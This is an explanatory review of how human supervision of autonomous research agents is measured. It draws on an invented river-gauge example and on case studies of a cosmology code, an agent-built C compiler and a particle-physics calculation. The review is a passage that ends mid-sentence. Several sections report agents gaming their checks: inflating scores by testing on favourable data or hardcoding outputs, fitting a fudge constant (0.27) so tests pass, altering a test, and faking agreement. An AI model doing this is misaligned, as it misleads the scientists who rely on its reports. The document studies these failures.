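# Human Supervision of Autonomous Research Agents: Few Human Judgments, Many Agent Actions

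## What a human supervisor of a research agent does, and how it is measured

A research agent is a language model, connected to tools such as a command line or a laboratory instrument, that works on a research problem. It repeatedly plans a step, carries it out, reads the result and chooses the next one, without a person prompting it each time. By 2026 scientists had given such agents projects in materials science, X-ray physics, galactic dynamics and machine learning, some lasting about a day and others months. The supervising scientist may write little or none of the code, but sets the task, approves some steps, corrects others and judges the results. It is hard to say how much the results depend on this supervision, partly because researchers have no agreed way of measuring it.

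### The basic terms, in an invented example

Suppose a hydrologist wants to know whether the summer flow of a small river has fallen since 1980, and whether a lack of rain explains it. She gives an agent the daily readings of one river gauge, the rainfall records and an account on a computer. Every action the agent takes, such as running a script or reading a file, is a tool call. Over two weeks it makes 3,000 of them in twelve continuous runs, called sessions. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the agent starts each session without memory of the earlier ones unless it receives written notes. The twelve sessions, all aimed at one question, form a campaign.

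The project record is the code, logs and notes that the campaign leaves behind. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, advises users to have the agent keep a running file, like lab notes, and above all to list failed approaches, because later sessions will otherwise repeat them. The river agent might note that two drought years dominate any straight-line trend. *MatHarness* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller record for computational materials research. It holds plans, failed experiments, every human act, and every scientific claim, labeled as tentative, validated or rejected. People may not edit files directly in this system, so all steering goes through the log.

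An agent's own notes can be wrong, though. In three of the five research runs in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), the agent mistook an old message for a new one after software condensed its conversation, and it extended its deadline by up to 260 seconds. The paper takes its timings from a separate management record.

The hydrologist also wants a check that can run without her. A government agency has published low-flow figures for a neighbouring river, and she requires the agent's code to reproduce them to within one per cent. An automatic comparison of this kind, between an agent's output and trusted reference values, is called an oracle test. It tests the code but cannot show whether her own gauge is reliable.

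The agent tracks its day-to-day progress with another number, how closely its rainfall model fits the gauge readings. This number is a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for the real goal. The agent can improve it without getting any nearer to that goal, for instance by leaving out years that the model fits badly. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Zhong and colleagues, who found that agents inflated their results when they scored their own work, sometimes by testing on a favourable subset of the data and sometimes by writing the desired outputs into the code. One remedy is an auditor agent, a second AI agent that checks the first one's plans, runs and claims. In the river campaign, the auditor might notice that years had been left out.

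In 1997 the river authority moved the gauge below the intake of a mill channel, and the readings have been a fifth lower since. The agent's code passes the oracle test, the model fits and no years are missing, so the agent wrongly concludes that the river is drying up. The hydrologist looks at the plot and sees a sudden drop where she expected a gradual decline. She remembers the move and tells the agent to treat the periods before and after it separately, and the decline disappears. Her message is an intervention, a human act that changes what the agent does next.

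### Where in a campaign a person can act

Papers divide research into phases differently. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) lists eight steps, and the survey *AutoResearch AI* (2026) uses five. Six are enough here. Real campaigns return to earlier phases, since a failed run can expose a bad design or call for a new question.

| Phase | What the river agent does | What the hydrologist can do |
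|---|---|---|
| Question | Reads earlier studies of the river | Sets the task, the data and the limits |
| Design | Proposes a trend test and a rainfall model | Approves or changes the plan |
| Execution | Writes and runs the scripts | Stops or corrects a run |
| Analysis | Plots and interprets the results | Inspects the plots, asks for another check |
| Claims | Drafts the sentence "summer flow has fallen" | Accepts, weakens or rejects it |
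| Writing | Writes the paper | Reviews and edits the draft |

Much of the human work comes before the agent's first tool call. In *galpy with differentiable, accelerated backends* (2026), a paper on software for galactic dynamics that an agent wrote over five months, the human author set the goals, constraints and acceptance criteria. In *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026), a case study on searching telecom support tickets, the agents started from documentation, a dataset, a codebase, an evaluation pipeline and baselines that people had already built. A tally of human work that begins when the agent starts omits all of this preparation.

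Once the agent has a plan, it may have to stop at an approval gate, a fixed point where it waits for a human decision. These decisions vary widely. Anthropic's Claude Science product shows the user a permission card when the agent needs to run code, reach a network host or use a saved credential. These cards protect the computer and the data, but the hydrologist could click through forty of them without judging anything about the river. A single gate on the choice of trend test would draw on her expertise.

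The person may be absent while the agent works. The galpy agent, for example, ran for about two weeks without supervision. The person can then make a correction midway only if they check in at the right moment or the agent asks a question. *AI Agents in Scientific Teams Should Be Studied as Human-Agent Systems* (Emami, Willard and colleagues, 2026) tested how often an agent asks. It used GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, on ten research tasks that went from an idea to a report. When the agent had a tool for asking questions and was encouraged to use it, it asked only one question across all ten tasks, and it preferred to make assumptions when resources were missing. When it was ordered to ask before every action, it asked 92 questions. Each time, an automatic message told it to continue, so the experiment shows when an agent asks but not how much a good answer would have helped.

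Usage data from a stronger product look different. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a summary of Anthropic's study of its own coding agent, the agent stops for clarification more often than users interrupt it as tasks grow more complex. Experienced users let more steps run without reading them, but also interrupt more often when something looks odd. A measure that combines approvals and corrections would miss this shift from approving to correcting.

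According to *AutoResearch AI*, the human role has proved hardest to hand over in the claims phase. The survey ranks research systems from L0 (humans do everything) to L4 (the AI needs no human for routine work). It puts existing systems, even those that run from idea to manuscript, at L2 at most, "human-verified, AI-executed". At that level people still set the agenda, decide whether a line of work should continue, check whether the outputs are valid and decide when a result is reliable enough to use. However long its automated pipeline, a system reaches L3 only when its ordinary decisions no longer depend on routine human checking.

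*When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026) proposes giving agents tasks whose actions people can reverse and whose errors they can inspect, while keeping human authority over goals, validity, interpretation and consequential use. But when Emami and colleagues sorted 19 research systems by the main way they receive human feedback, seven received it as an overall verdict on the finished product. A hydrologist using such a system would not see an abrupt step in her plotted data until the agent had built a whole paper on it.

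### The claim under examination

*PaperClaw* (2026) presents a system for writing research papers in which the system does the routine work and a researcher makes the judgments at the decision points. The stronger claim here is that the agent takes nearly all the actions and a few human judgments decide whether the result is right. The river story fits this claim, with 3,000 tool calls and one message that overturned the answer. The campaign of Fei and colleagues, with 16 human interventions and 13,679 tool calls, seems at first to fit it too.

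The claim has three parts, and each can be true without the others:

- Interventions are few.
- They are decisive: without them the result would have been wrong, or much worse.
- The agent could not have supplied them, whether in a later session, through an auditor agent or with the help of an automatic test.

The hydrologist's correction was rare and decisive. But if the gauge's history was in a file in the same archive as the readings, an agent could have opened the file and found that the gauge had been moved. In that case, the campaign lacked an instruction to read station histories, and her memory happened to make up for it.

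Interventions can also matter without determining what an agent discovers. In *Pando* (2026), a study of methods for working out what drives a language model's answers, an agent received 22 human inputs in 25.5 hours. *Pando* reports that none of them directed the agent toward any of its nine breakthroughs. It describes a suggestion to try radical approaches as the most consequential input, because it got the agent out of a run of small tweaks, but the agent came up with the approach that followed. Whether that input was "decisive" depends on whether the word covers when a discovery is made or only what is discovered.

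### What the measures count

The simplest measure is the number of interventions, but it gives a one-word approval the same weight as a redesign. *Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill* (2026) reports four steering events: the research brief, an order to go back to the idea stage and use real observational data, a reminder that references did not count toward the page limit, and comments on the draft. This count treats all four equally and omits a later step in which a person prompted another model to adapt the format and check the citations.

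It is also unclear what counts as one intervention. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) list nine interventions over about ten weeks in which an agent designed image-recognition networks, and they call all nine strategic. One entry includes a menu of five example directions. The agent later tried adaptations of all five, and Safdar and Saadeldin classify the menu as an intervention that shaped the direction of the research. The opening brief, also counted as one entry, came with a workflow that kept a change only if it improved the score. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of the agent's preference for small, safe steps to that rule. The tally records a standing rule like this at most once, even though the rule affects every experiment.

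Fei and colleagues sort interventions by role, and they also split the total:

H = H_cap + H_run

H is the number of interventions, H_cap the one-time fixes that someone writes down as reusable instructions, and H_run the oversight that every new campaign needs. The system's developers expect H_cap to shrink toward zero over later campaigns and regard H_run as the true measure of the human burden. The split is sensible, but with only one campaign, the decline in H_cap is the developers' own forecast.

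Other researchers divide the agent's activity by the human's. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report by the developers of an AI system on their own work, tracks logged agent actions per human prompt over seven-day windows for 22 people. DeBardeleben cites OpenAI's figure of 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday in its research organisation by mid-August 2026, but adds that throughput need not translate into scientific progress. Counting tool calls gives the same weight to listing a folder's contents as to launching a simulation that runs for days. An agent can also raise the ratio by splitting its work into smaller steps, with no change in what the human does. How long an agent runs without stopping has a similar defect as a measure, and Anthropic calls it an imperfect proxy for autonomy.

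The share of sessions with an intervention is easy to compute, but it depends on how the software divides the work. If the hydrologist intervened in three of twelve sessions, her share is 25 per cent. If the software had divided the same work into thirty sessions, her share might have been 10 per cent. The measure also omits her review when she reads every log in a session and finds nothing wrong.

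Luthra and colleagues show how much the human's measured share of the work can depend on the unit counted. One scientist and a team of Claude-based agents ran three X-ray experiments, and an auditor agent then traced ideas, decisions and corrections through the complete transcripts. The human's share was as follows.

| What one counts | Human share across the three experiments |
|---|---|
| Text written, in tokens (the word fragments that models process) | under 1% |
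| Separate ideas proposed | 20–21% |
| Decisions on other participants' ideas | 51–55% |
| Messages whose main purpose was an idea | 58–72% |

All four figures describe the same work. The figures for ideas and messages differ because the leading agent put many ideas into messages that mainly served another purpose. The figure for decisions measures the claim most directly, but it is harder to establish than a token count because a model has to judge which message settled which idea. The team checked samples against human annotators and two OpenAI models, and the main patterns held. None of the four figures includes the time the scientist spent reading.

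Human hours would include it, but few projects record them. *AI Agents as a Research Team* (2026), a case study in stellar spectroscopy, states that it has neither a complete count of interventions nor a measure of the authors' effort. Hours also don't distinguish close reading from skimming, and one person can take in only so much agent output. Emami and colleagues propose two substitutes that are easier to measure. "Review Time" is, despite its name, a language model's rating of how concise the agent's questions are and how long and rambling its reports are. "Intervention Density" is the amount of text that differs between the agent's draft and the human's final version, so changing "has fallen" to "has not fallen" counts as a trivial edit even though it reverses the meaning.

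The number of errors a supervisor catches is the measure closest to the claim. A useful tally records who introduced, noticed and repaired each error, as Luthra and colleagues do. In their experiments, the human caught other participants' errors in 8 to 18 per cent of all corrections. That share is modest, but the figure gives a misread setting the same weight as a misdirected measurement. Any such tally also omits errors that nobody caught. Credit can be hard to assign too. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) reports two project errors, a faulty statistic and a draft that an agent had silently shortened, and credits their discovery to a set of safeguards that includes automatic gates and the authors' own review. That summary is not enough to tell whether a person or a script found them.

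### What would count as evidence

To show that interventions are few, a project needs to define "intervention" in advance and keep a complete log. The log should include preparation before the campaign, approvals that changed nothing, and hours of reading that led to no message.

To test whether her correction was decisive, the hydrologist could go back to the session before it and restart the agent ten times without it. If the agent reports a drying river in eight runs, but in the other two opens the station history and finds the move unaided, then it usually needed her correction but could sometimes do without it. A single restart would be weak evidence, because the same model can take a different path on each run. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that they have one trajectory and no estimate of this variation. Where restarts are too expensive, weaker evidence is that the conclusion changed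 after the intervention and that an independent reference confirms the new one.

Whether the agent could have supplied the judgment is a question about a particular model at a particular date. A direct test gives a model the project record up to the moment of the correction, without the correction, and asks what is wrong. Emami and colleagues approach the matter through a simple formula,

U(H,A) = CA(H,A) − CD(H,A)

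where U is the value of a team of humans H and agents A, CA its advantage over its best member working alone, and CD the cost of working together. If the agent alone does as well as the team, CA is zero and the supervisor adds only cost. The authors call this a toy model and do not measure its terms. One way they suggest to estimate CA is to let a stronger language model play the scientist, which would assume the very thing in question here, that a model can stand in for the supervisor.

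Measuring supervision also requires a record of the times the human was wrong. The supervisor is usually an author of the paper and has good reason to remember the corrections that worked. In the X-ray experiments, the scientist gave the agents the wrong data folder, a value off by a factor of ten and an inaccurate detector distance, and the agents caught all three errors. The Pando researchers urged their agent to try a method it had considered and put aside, and the test showed that the agent had been right. Mistakes like these need to be recorded because an agent generally does what its supervisor tells it. If the hydrologist had misremembered the year of the move, the agent would still have split the readings where it was told to, and the log would contain one more intervention that changed the result.

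## A physicist and a coding agent build cosmology software

In *Physics Is All You Need?*, the physicist Nguyen (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of supervising Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, over 12 working days and 57 sessions. The agent wrote CLAX-PT, about 2,100 lines of software that predicts how galaxies cluster. Nguyen, the paper's only author, sorts 15 events, mostly bugs and their repairs, by who resolved them. The agent resolved ten alone, Nguyen sped up the resolution of two, and three needed human judgment. Nguyen concludes that whether anyone could trust the code depended more on the supervision protocol than on the model's ability.

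### What the agent had to compute

A power spectrum describes how strongly galaxies cluster at each length scale. Sound waves in the early universe left small wiggles in this spectrum, and cosmologists use these wiggles as a ruler for cosmic distances. Large-scale flows of matter have since moved galaxies and blurred the pattern, so a prediction has to damp the wiggles by the right amount. An error of even 1 per cent in such effects can bias the cosmological parameters that researchers infer from a survey.

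On the largest scales a simple "linear" calculation is enough. On somewhat smaller scales cosmologists add a correction, the one-loop term. CLASS-PT, an established program written in C, already computes both. CLAX-PT repeats the calculation in JAX, a Python library whose programs can also compute derivatives, which measure how a result changes with each input. In *Fast and accurate differentiable code of the galaxy power spectrum*, Kobayashi and Akitsu (2026) present another JAX code for the same purpose. They explain that a fit to survey data has to handle many unknown parameters at once, and that derivatives make the search through them efficient.

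A survey infers a galaxy's distance from its redshift, but the galaxy's own motion toward or away from Earth also changes the redshift. This distorts the survey's map along the line of sight, so clustering in the map depends on direction. Cosmologists summarize that dependence with a few curves called multipoles. The monopole is the average over all directions, the quadrupole captures the main contrast between directions, and the hexadecapole captures a finer pattern. CLAX-PT returns nine spectra: three without the distortion, and three multipoles each for matter and for galaxies.

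### The protocol and the first 24 sessions

Nguyen set the rules before the agent wrote any code, and took most of them from an earlier project at Anthropic. In that project, which Carlini described in early 2026 in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, 16 agents wrote a compiler and used automatic tests, rather than a person's feedback, to check their progress.

In the cosmology project, CLASS-PT served as the oracle. Each function's test was written before the function, so the agent always had the correct output to compare with. A shared changelog carried notes from one session to the next. Tests printed at most 10 lines when they passed and 20 when they failed, so that their output didn't fill the session's context. When a bug had several plausible causes, the physicist started several sessions in parallel, each on its own copy of the code.

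Nguyen singles out two further rules as critical. One banned fudge factors, which are numbers adjusted until a test passes. If a test failed by 0.2 per cent, there was a real bug to find. The other rule required tests at several sets of cosmological parameters, so that the agent could not tune the code to the standard, or fiducial, set.

The arrangement worked well at first. In 24 sessions the agent dealt with nine bugs, mostly by comparing intermediate results with the reference until it found where they diverged. For example, it had laid out one matrix by rows where the reference used columns, and had spaced a grid evenly where the calculation needed logarithmic spacing. The changelog worked as intended here, since no later session returned to the grid problem. The three undistorted spectra soon agreed with CLASS-PT to within 1 per cent.

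The agent also mapped the 14,000 lines of CLASS-PT source without being told to. It found two parallel branches of the calculation, which treat the redshift distortion differently, and used the simpler one as its model. Nguyen considers this choice reasonable because the tests did not involve the geometric corrections that the more complex branch also handles.

### Thirty-three sessions in the wrong design

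The six multipoles failed their tests by 8 to 86 per cent. In sessions 24 to 56 the agent tried to repair them by adjusting coefficients, adding angular terms, changing the rule for numerical integration and checking matrix entries against the reference one by one. Each repair improved one multipole and made another worse. The agent logged its attempts faithfully and did not repeat them across sessions, so nothing in the changelog suggested that the approach as a whole was wrong.

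The problem was an assumption that came with the simpler branch, that the flows of matter blur the wiggles equally in every direction. In a map distorted by redshift they do not. The damping multiplies the wiggles by e^(−k²Σ_tot²), where k is the wavenumber (large k means small distances) and

Σ_tot²(μ) = [1 + f(2 + f)μ²] Σ² + f²μ²(μ² − 1) δΣ²

Here μ is the cosine of the angle to the line of sight, and f is the growth rate of cosmic structure. Σ² is the damping in a map without distortion, and δΣ² is a correction that slightly weakens the damping at intermediate angles.

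Across the line of sight, μ is 0 and the formula reduces to Σ². Along the line of sight, μ is 1, the second term vanishes, and the bracket becomes 1 + 2f + f², or (1 + f)². *Infrared Resummation for Biased Tracers in Redshift Space* (2018) derives this factor. It arises because a flow along the line of sight also changes the galaxies' redshifts, so their displacement appears 1 + f times as large in the map. With a growth rate of 0.7, the damping term is 1.7² = 2.89 times as large along the line of sight as across it. If the exponential leaves 61 per cent of a wiggle's height across the line of sight, it leaves 24 per cent along it.

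The agent's design could not reproduce this because it did the averaging over directions in advance. When the damping is the same in every direction, it comes out of the average as a common factor, leaving a polynomial in μ whose average a programmer can compute once and store as a table of fixed coefficients. When the damping depends on direction, μ is in the exponent, and the average changes with the scale, the growth rate and the amount of damping. The agent was searching for fixed coefficients, but none could be correct for all values of these quantities.

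Nguyen first tried a generic prompt with no physics in it, suggesting that the architecture might be wrong and asking the agent to reconsider it instead of tuning coefficients. The agent reaffirmed its design and kept tuning. Nguyen then named the missing concept, direction-dependent damping, and proposed computing the full spectrum at a set of directions, then combining the results numerically into multipoles. With this concept, the agent recognised that it should follow the second branch of CLASS-PT, and it rebuilt the code in a single session. The errors fell to 1 to 2 per cent or below, and four of the six multipoles passed at once.

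The intervention was decisive for this run, but it may not have had to come from a physicist. Nguyen did not try a simple hint, such as telling the agent to compare the failing code with the other branch, and acknowledges that a different agent with good search tools might have found the answer unprompted. *Non-linear perturbation theory extension of the Boltzmann code CLASS* (2020), which documents the reference code, gives both the formula and the complete expression for the galaxy spectrum that uses it. Telling the agent to check every formula against that paper might have ended the stall, much as telling the hydrologist's agent to read station histories might have prevented its error about the river.

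The oracle detected the fault behind the stall, reporting errors of up to 86 per cent throughout, but its output gave no indication of which assumption had caused it. Nguyen's statement that all three problems requiring human judgment "evaded oracle detection" does not fit this case.

Nguyen proposes that a human review the work when about 5 to 10 sessions pass without steady improvement in the target measure, and estimates that this rule would have caught the problem near session 30 instead of session 56. That would probably have saved only about three days. Nguyen dates the last of the nine early bugs to 4 April 2026 and the redesign to 8 April, so the stall seems to have lasted about four days, at roughly eight sessions a day. The rule would have brought in the physicist after about a day. It also has to allow for parallel work, because five sessions running at once could reach the limit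 within an hour or so. The reviewer would still have to know, or find out, that the damping depends on direction.

### The constant 0.27

After the redesign, two quadrupoles still failed by 1 to 2 per cent. The agent traced the error to the tree-level spectrum, the part of the prediction without the one-loop correction. Its code computed

P_tree = P_nw + e^(−k²Σ²) (1 + k²Σ²) P_w

where P_nw is the smooth part of the spectrum and P_w the wiggles. The k²Σ² inside the bracket has a specific job. The one-loop correction already contains some of the blurring, and as *Non-linear perturbation theory extension of the Boltzmann code CLASS* explains, this term keeps the calculation from counting it twice. For a small value x = k²Σ², e^(−x) is roughly 1 − x, and multiplying by 1 + x cancels the first-order damping. The one-loop term then supplies it alone.

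The agent put a constant, α, in front of this correction and tried values between 0 and 1. At 0.27 the worst error across all nine spectra fell below 1 per cent, and the agent committed the change with a passing test suite. Nguyen's wording is not entirely clear about what α multiplied. If it multiplied the whole bracket, almost three-quarters of the wiggles would disappear even on the largest scales, where there is almost nothing to damp, so it presumably multiplied only k²Σ². In that case the formula behaves like 1 − 0.73x for small x, which means the code counted 73 per cent of the first-order blurring twice.

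A small calculation suggests why this helped. The table shows the share of the wiggles that each version of the tree-level formula retains in the case above, where the growth rate is 0.7 and k²Σ² is 0.5.

| Version | Across the line of sight | Along the line of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Correct formula, with direction-dependent damping | 91% | 58% |
| Agent's formula before the constant | 91% | 91% |
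| Agent's formula with 0.27 | 69% | 69% |

The agent's original formula left the wiggles too strong along the line of sight. The constant weakened them in every direction, so they became too weak across the line of sight and stayed too strong along it. These errors partly cancel in an average over directions, and the result fell within the tolerance of the tests. But the balance depends on the growth rate and the amount of damping, which both change with the cosmology and the age of the universe, so there is no reason to expect a constant fitted for one cosmology and age to work for others.

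Nguyen states that 0.27 would give wrong predictions at any other cosmology, but does not report measuring the error at one. The protocol required tests at several cosmologies from the start, and Nguyen says they did not catch the constant, so either they were not run on this change or the constant passed them. If it passed, the prediction errors were smaller than the paper suggests, at least at the cosmologies tested.

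The physicist exposed the problem by asking what α corresponded to in the derivation, or whether the agent had copied it from the CLASS-PT source. The agent confirmed that it came from neither. Nguyen also credits a test that set α to zero. The undistorted spectra then missed their targets by more than 1 per cent, which Nguyen takes as a sign that the constant was compensating for a structural defect. That test alone is weak evidence, because deleting a genuine term from a correct formula would also increase the errors, and setting α to zero here removes a term that belongs in the formula. The question about the constant's origin seems to have done more than the test to expose the problem.

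The physicist pointed out that the tree-level part should have the same direction-dependent damping as the rest of the calculation. The agent fixed this in three lines by moving that part inside the existing loop over directions, and all nine spectra then passed without any tuned number. The repair came only 50 minutes after the agent added the constant.

The written protocol had included a rule against fudge factors throughout. The agent did not report a violation because it treated α as a free parameter in an existing formula. The mistake is somewhat understandable, since the same theory contains several free parameters that cosmologists fit to data, but each of those represents a specific physical effect. The agent did at least report its constant openly, whereas another agent, working on a theoretical calculation, faked agreement.

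### Right numbers and right reasons

Nguyen bases the paper's main argument on this episode. An oracle test checks whether the code produces the right numbers at the points tested, while the physicist asks whether it produces them for the right reasons. Nguyen calls the ability to ask this unprompted "explanatory agency", and argues that only the physicist can detect the error when a wrong mechanism produces the right numbers.

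One can object that this is mainly a shortage of tests, since a wrong reason would produce wrong numbers at some point nobody has checked yet. CLASS-PT can compute reference values for any cosmology, so if 0.27 is as wrong as Nguyen believes, enough additional test points would reveal it without anyone asking about reasons. If they never did, it would be hard to say in what sense the predictions were wrong.

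The objection holds only for software that copies an existing program. A project that goes beyond its reference has no oracle for the new part, so the derivation is the only ground for trusting the result. The oracle is also an approximation. *Non-linear perturbation theory extension of the Boltzmann code CLASS* lists four possible sources of error in its treatment of the blurring, including the imperfect separation of the wiggles from the smooth spectrum. Agreement with CLASS-PT to within 1 per cent shows that the agent copied the calculation faithfully, but not how good the calculation is. Kobayashi and Akitsu also compared their code with direct numerical integration of the same equations and found errors of around 0.01 per cent. This is a stricter test of the numerical method, but it does not test the physics.

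The claim that only the physicist can detect such errors is harder to defend, because the agent answered the decisive question correctly as soon as it was asked. Nguyen therefore suggests requiring the agent, whenever it introduces a parameter, to state what that parameter corresponds to in the reference theory. An automatic check could also set each tuned coefficient to a limiting value and rerun the tests. If such a routine worked, a supervisor would need to think of the question only once, and the intervention would be what Fei and colleagues call a one-time fix rather than recurring oversight. Nguyen has not yet shown that it would work, and an agent that must justify every parameter may produce a plausible justification for a bad one.

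### A compiler built against tests

Nguyen argues that the compiler project had no gap between numbers and reasons. On this view, agents could build a compiler without sustained supervision because tests fully capture whether it is correct. Carlini reports that in two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, agents running Anthropic's Opus 4.6 wrote 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler can build the core of the Linux operating system for three families of processors, and it passes 99 per cent of the tests in most compiler test suites. Carlini works for Anthropic, but the code is public and others have examined it.

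He worked hard on the tests instead of steering the agents from step to step. He writes that agents will solve whatever problem the tests define, so the tests have to be "nearly perfect". He watched for recurring mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. When new features began to break old ones, he added a system that checked every change against the existing functions.

The compiler project also stalled, because building the Linux kernel is one giant task and all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini changed the tests to compile most of the files with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random remainder with the new one. If the result failed, the fault lay in that remainder, so each agent could work on a different bug. This looks much like Nguyen's redesign, since in both cases a person saw why the work was not converging and changed its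 structure. But Carlini did not need to know what was wrong with any particular file, whereas Nguyen had to know the physics of the damping.

Passing tests did not make the compiler correct, either. Lattner (2026), an experienced compiler engineer, reviewed it in *The Claude C Compiler* and found design choices that seemed aimed at passing tests. He predicted that the compiler would not generalise well beyond them. Regehr (2026), whose research group develops tools that test compilers with randomly generated programs, then ran such tests on the compiler and found 11 bugs that made it silently produce wrong output.

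The repairs that followed support the case for better tests. Regehr gave each bug to another coding agent, Codex, with only a minimal failing program and two trusted compilers for comparison. After the 11 repairs, about 200,000 further programs from each of his two tools revealed no more errors. He had to discard one bad repair, which the agent made after he had given it an invalid test program. The compiler's architecture proved sound, at least for the part of C that his tools cover. Regehr had thought it quite possible that the architecture suited only the original tests and could never handle C more generally. In that case, as with CLAX-PT's fixed coefficients, no series of small repairs would have helped.

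So the difference between compilers and physics is one of degree. Compiler engineers have decades of test programs, several trusted compilers and tools that generate unlimited new cases. Nguyen's agent had one reference program and a limited set of test points. Even so, the compiler's tests allowed one shortcut. The compiler could not produce compact enough code for an early phase of starting Linux on x86 processors, so it uses GCC for that phase, which Carlini describes as cheating.

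### Checking the tally

The paper's most quotable result is Nguyen's division of the 15 events into groups of ten, two and three, but the paper reaches that total in three different ways.

| Version | Agent alone | Physicist sped it up | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | 10 | 2 | 3: the redesign, the rejection of 0.27, the correct tree-level formula |
| Rows of the appendix table | 11 | 2 | 2: the redesign, and a single row for rejecting 0.27 and deriving the correct formula |
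| Summary in the appendix | 10 | 2 | 3: the redesign, the rejection of 0.27, a change to a test |

One of the 11 rows labelled autonomous is the introduction of 0.27. The agent introduced it without help, but this hardly counts as resolving a problem. Without this row the count is ten, as in the main text. One of those ten is a change the agent made to a test. The hexadecapole passes through zero, where a percentage error becomes meaningless, so the agent's new measure divides the error by the curve's largest value. The reason is sound, though a supervisor should want to know whenever an agent alters a test it has to pass. Nguyen allows that stricter readers may exclude this event, which would leave nine problems that the agent resolved alone. Even by the new measure, the largest hexadecapole error is 1.43 per cent, somewhat above the accuracy of about 1 per cent that the paper gives for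 the whole code.

The main text and the table also differ on which two bugs the physicist helped resolve faster. Both list a wrong exponent. For the second bug, the main text lists a stray unit factor, which the agent resolved alone according to the table. The table instead lists a set of wrong coefficients.

These discrepancies are small, but Nguyen acknowledges a larger weakness. The development log records the repairs but not who proposed them, so the attribution depends partly on the supervisor's memory. The session transcripts would have settled many questions, but they had disappeared from the computer before the audit, along with any record of what the project cost to run. A second pass, made from the same log without consulting the first, agreed with it on who did what for 12 of the 15 events, but no second person rated them.

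Two of the three disputes concern bugs whose fixes the physicist may have sped up. The third concerns the redesign, where one pass recorded a failed generic prompt followed by the physics hint, and the other recorded only the hint. It is unfortunate that the passes disagree about the failed prompt, because it is much of the evidence that the agent needed a physical concept and not just a push. Nguyen does quote the prompt's wording. A session with another AI tool on the day before the redesign also supports Nguyen's authorship of the new procedure, but it is not evidence about the prompt.

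The paper reports no occasion on which the supervisor was wrong. Nguyen attributes this to selection: the physicist stepped in only after several sessions without progress, when almost any informed suggestion had a good chance of helping. Nobody judged the agent's decisions and the physicist's by the same standard. In the X-ray experiments of Luthra and colleagues, the agents caught several of the scientist's mistakes, which suggests that such a comparison might have shown mistakes by the physicist too.

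The conclusion that the protocol mattered more than the model also lacks a supporting comparison. Nguyen supervised one project under one protocol and did not compare models systematically. Separating the two influences would require running the same task with a stronger model under the same rules, and with the same model under weaker rules.

The nearest thing to a comparison is a related project with a less expert supervisor. In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, Mishra-Sharma (2026) describes how Opus 4.6 wrote a JAX program that predicts the afterglow of the Big Bang. Mishra-Sharma works at Anthropic and collaborated with Nguyen on CLAX, the code on which CLAX-PT builds. He had only a general familiarity with the subject and sometimes checked the agent's progress on his phone. For a while the agent tested its code at a single set of parameters, which Nguyen's rule was meant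 to prevent, and it spent hours on bugs "that a cosmologist would spot instantly". Within a few days the code still agreed with the reference program to better than 1 per cent on its main outputs, though it was not acceptably accurate in every regime. An expert would evidently have saved time on those bugs, but the project does not show whether an expert would also have found errors that remain in the code.

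### Who deserves the credit

Nguyen argues that authorship credit should depend on who could not have been replaced, not on who did the most work. The agent accounted for most of the session time, and the physicist did a small fraction of the work but made every decisive judgment. Any capable coding agent could have fixed the ordinary bugs against the same oracle, but no agent in the study could have replaced the physicist in the three interventions that mattered. Nguyen compares the physicist's role to advising a graduate student, but expects that a student who found 0.27 would grow uneasy and eventually ask where it came from. Until agents do the same, Nguyen argues, authorship and responsibility should stay with the supervisor, and software written this way should come with a supervision log, like a laboratory notebook.

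The principle is appealing, but its result depends on whom one considers as a replacement. No agent in this project supplied the damping formula, but many cosmologists could have, since it had been in print since 2018. The people who wrote CLASS-PT were arguably harder to replace than either the physicist or the agent, because there would have been no oracle without their program. People also become easier to replace as models improve. If a later model generates the question about the constant unprompted, a human will earn less credit for asking it than in April 2026. Responsibility differs from credit, and Nguyen's argument ties it too closely to what agents can do. Someone has to answer for a wrong prediction even if any competent colleague, or a better model, could have caught it.

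## A theoretical physicist supervises a calculation through text prompts alone

*Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026), an essay on Anthropic's website, describes a new calculation in particle theory. It was harder to check than the work of Nguyen's agent, which was copying a program that already gave trusted numbers, because the new calculation had no complete reference answer. Schwartz, a professor at Harvard, guided Claude Opus 4.5 through it in the last two weeks of December 2025 without editing a file himself. The work took 110 drafts and about 36 million tokens. He estimates that it would have taken one to two years with a graduate student, or three to five months alone. He wanted to list Claude as a co-author, but the preprint server forbids this because a language model cannot take responsibility for a paper, so he listed himself as the sole author and declared himself fully responsible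 for the content.

### What Claude had to calculate

When an electron and a positron collide at high energy, they can annihilate and produce a quark and an antiquark, which may in turn radiate gluons, the carriers of the strong force. Detectors record the outcome as narrow sprays of particles called jets. The C-parameter describes the shape of the whole event in one number, from 0 for two jets flying back to back to 1 for debris spread evenly in all directions:

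C = 3(λ₁λ₂ + λ₂λ₃ + λ₃λ₁)

The λs describe how the momentum is spread along three perpendicular axes. None is negative, and they add up to 1.

When the momenta of three particles balance, they lie in one plane, so one of the λs is zero and C reduces to 3λ₁λ₂, which cannot exceed 3 × ½ × ½ = 3/4. Three particles reach this maximum when they share the energy equally and fly apart at angles of 120 degrees. C can exceed 3/4 only if the event has at least four particles and some of the momentum points out of the plane.

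Theorists predict how often each value of C occurs by starting with a rough approximation and adding corrections. The first approximation includes only three particles, and its curve drops from well above zero just below 3/4 to zero beyond it. The next correction allows a fourth particle, but it contains terms such as ln²(C − 3/4), which grow without limit as C approaches 3/4 from above and give the prediction an infinite spike that does not exist in nature. *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (Schwartz, 2026) removes the spike by resummation, which adds up the largest logarithms from all the corrections. This turns the spike into a gentle slope called a Sudakov shoulder.

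The calculation rests on a factorization formula, which splits the problem into parts that a theorist can work out separately:

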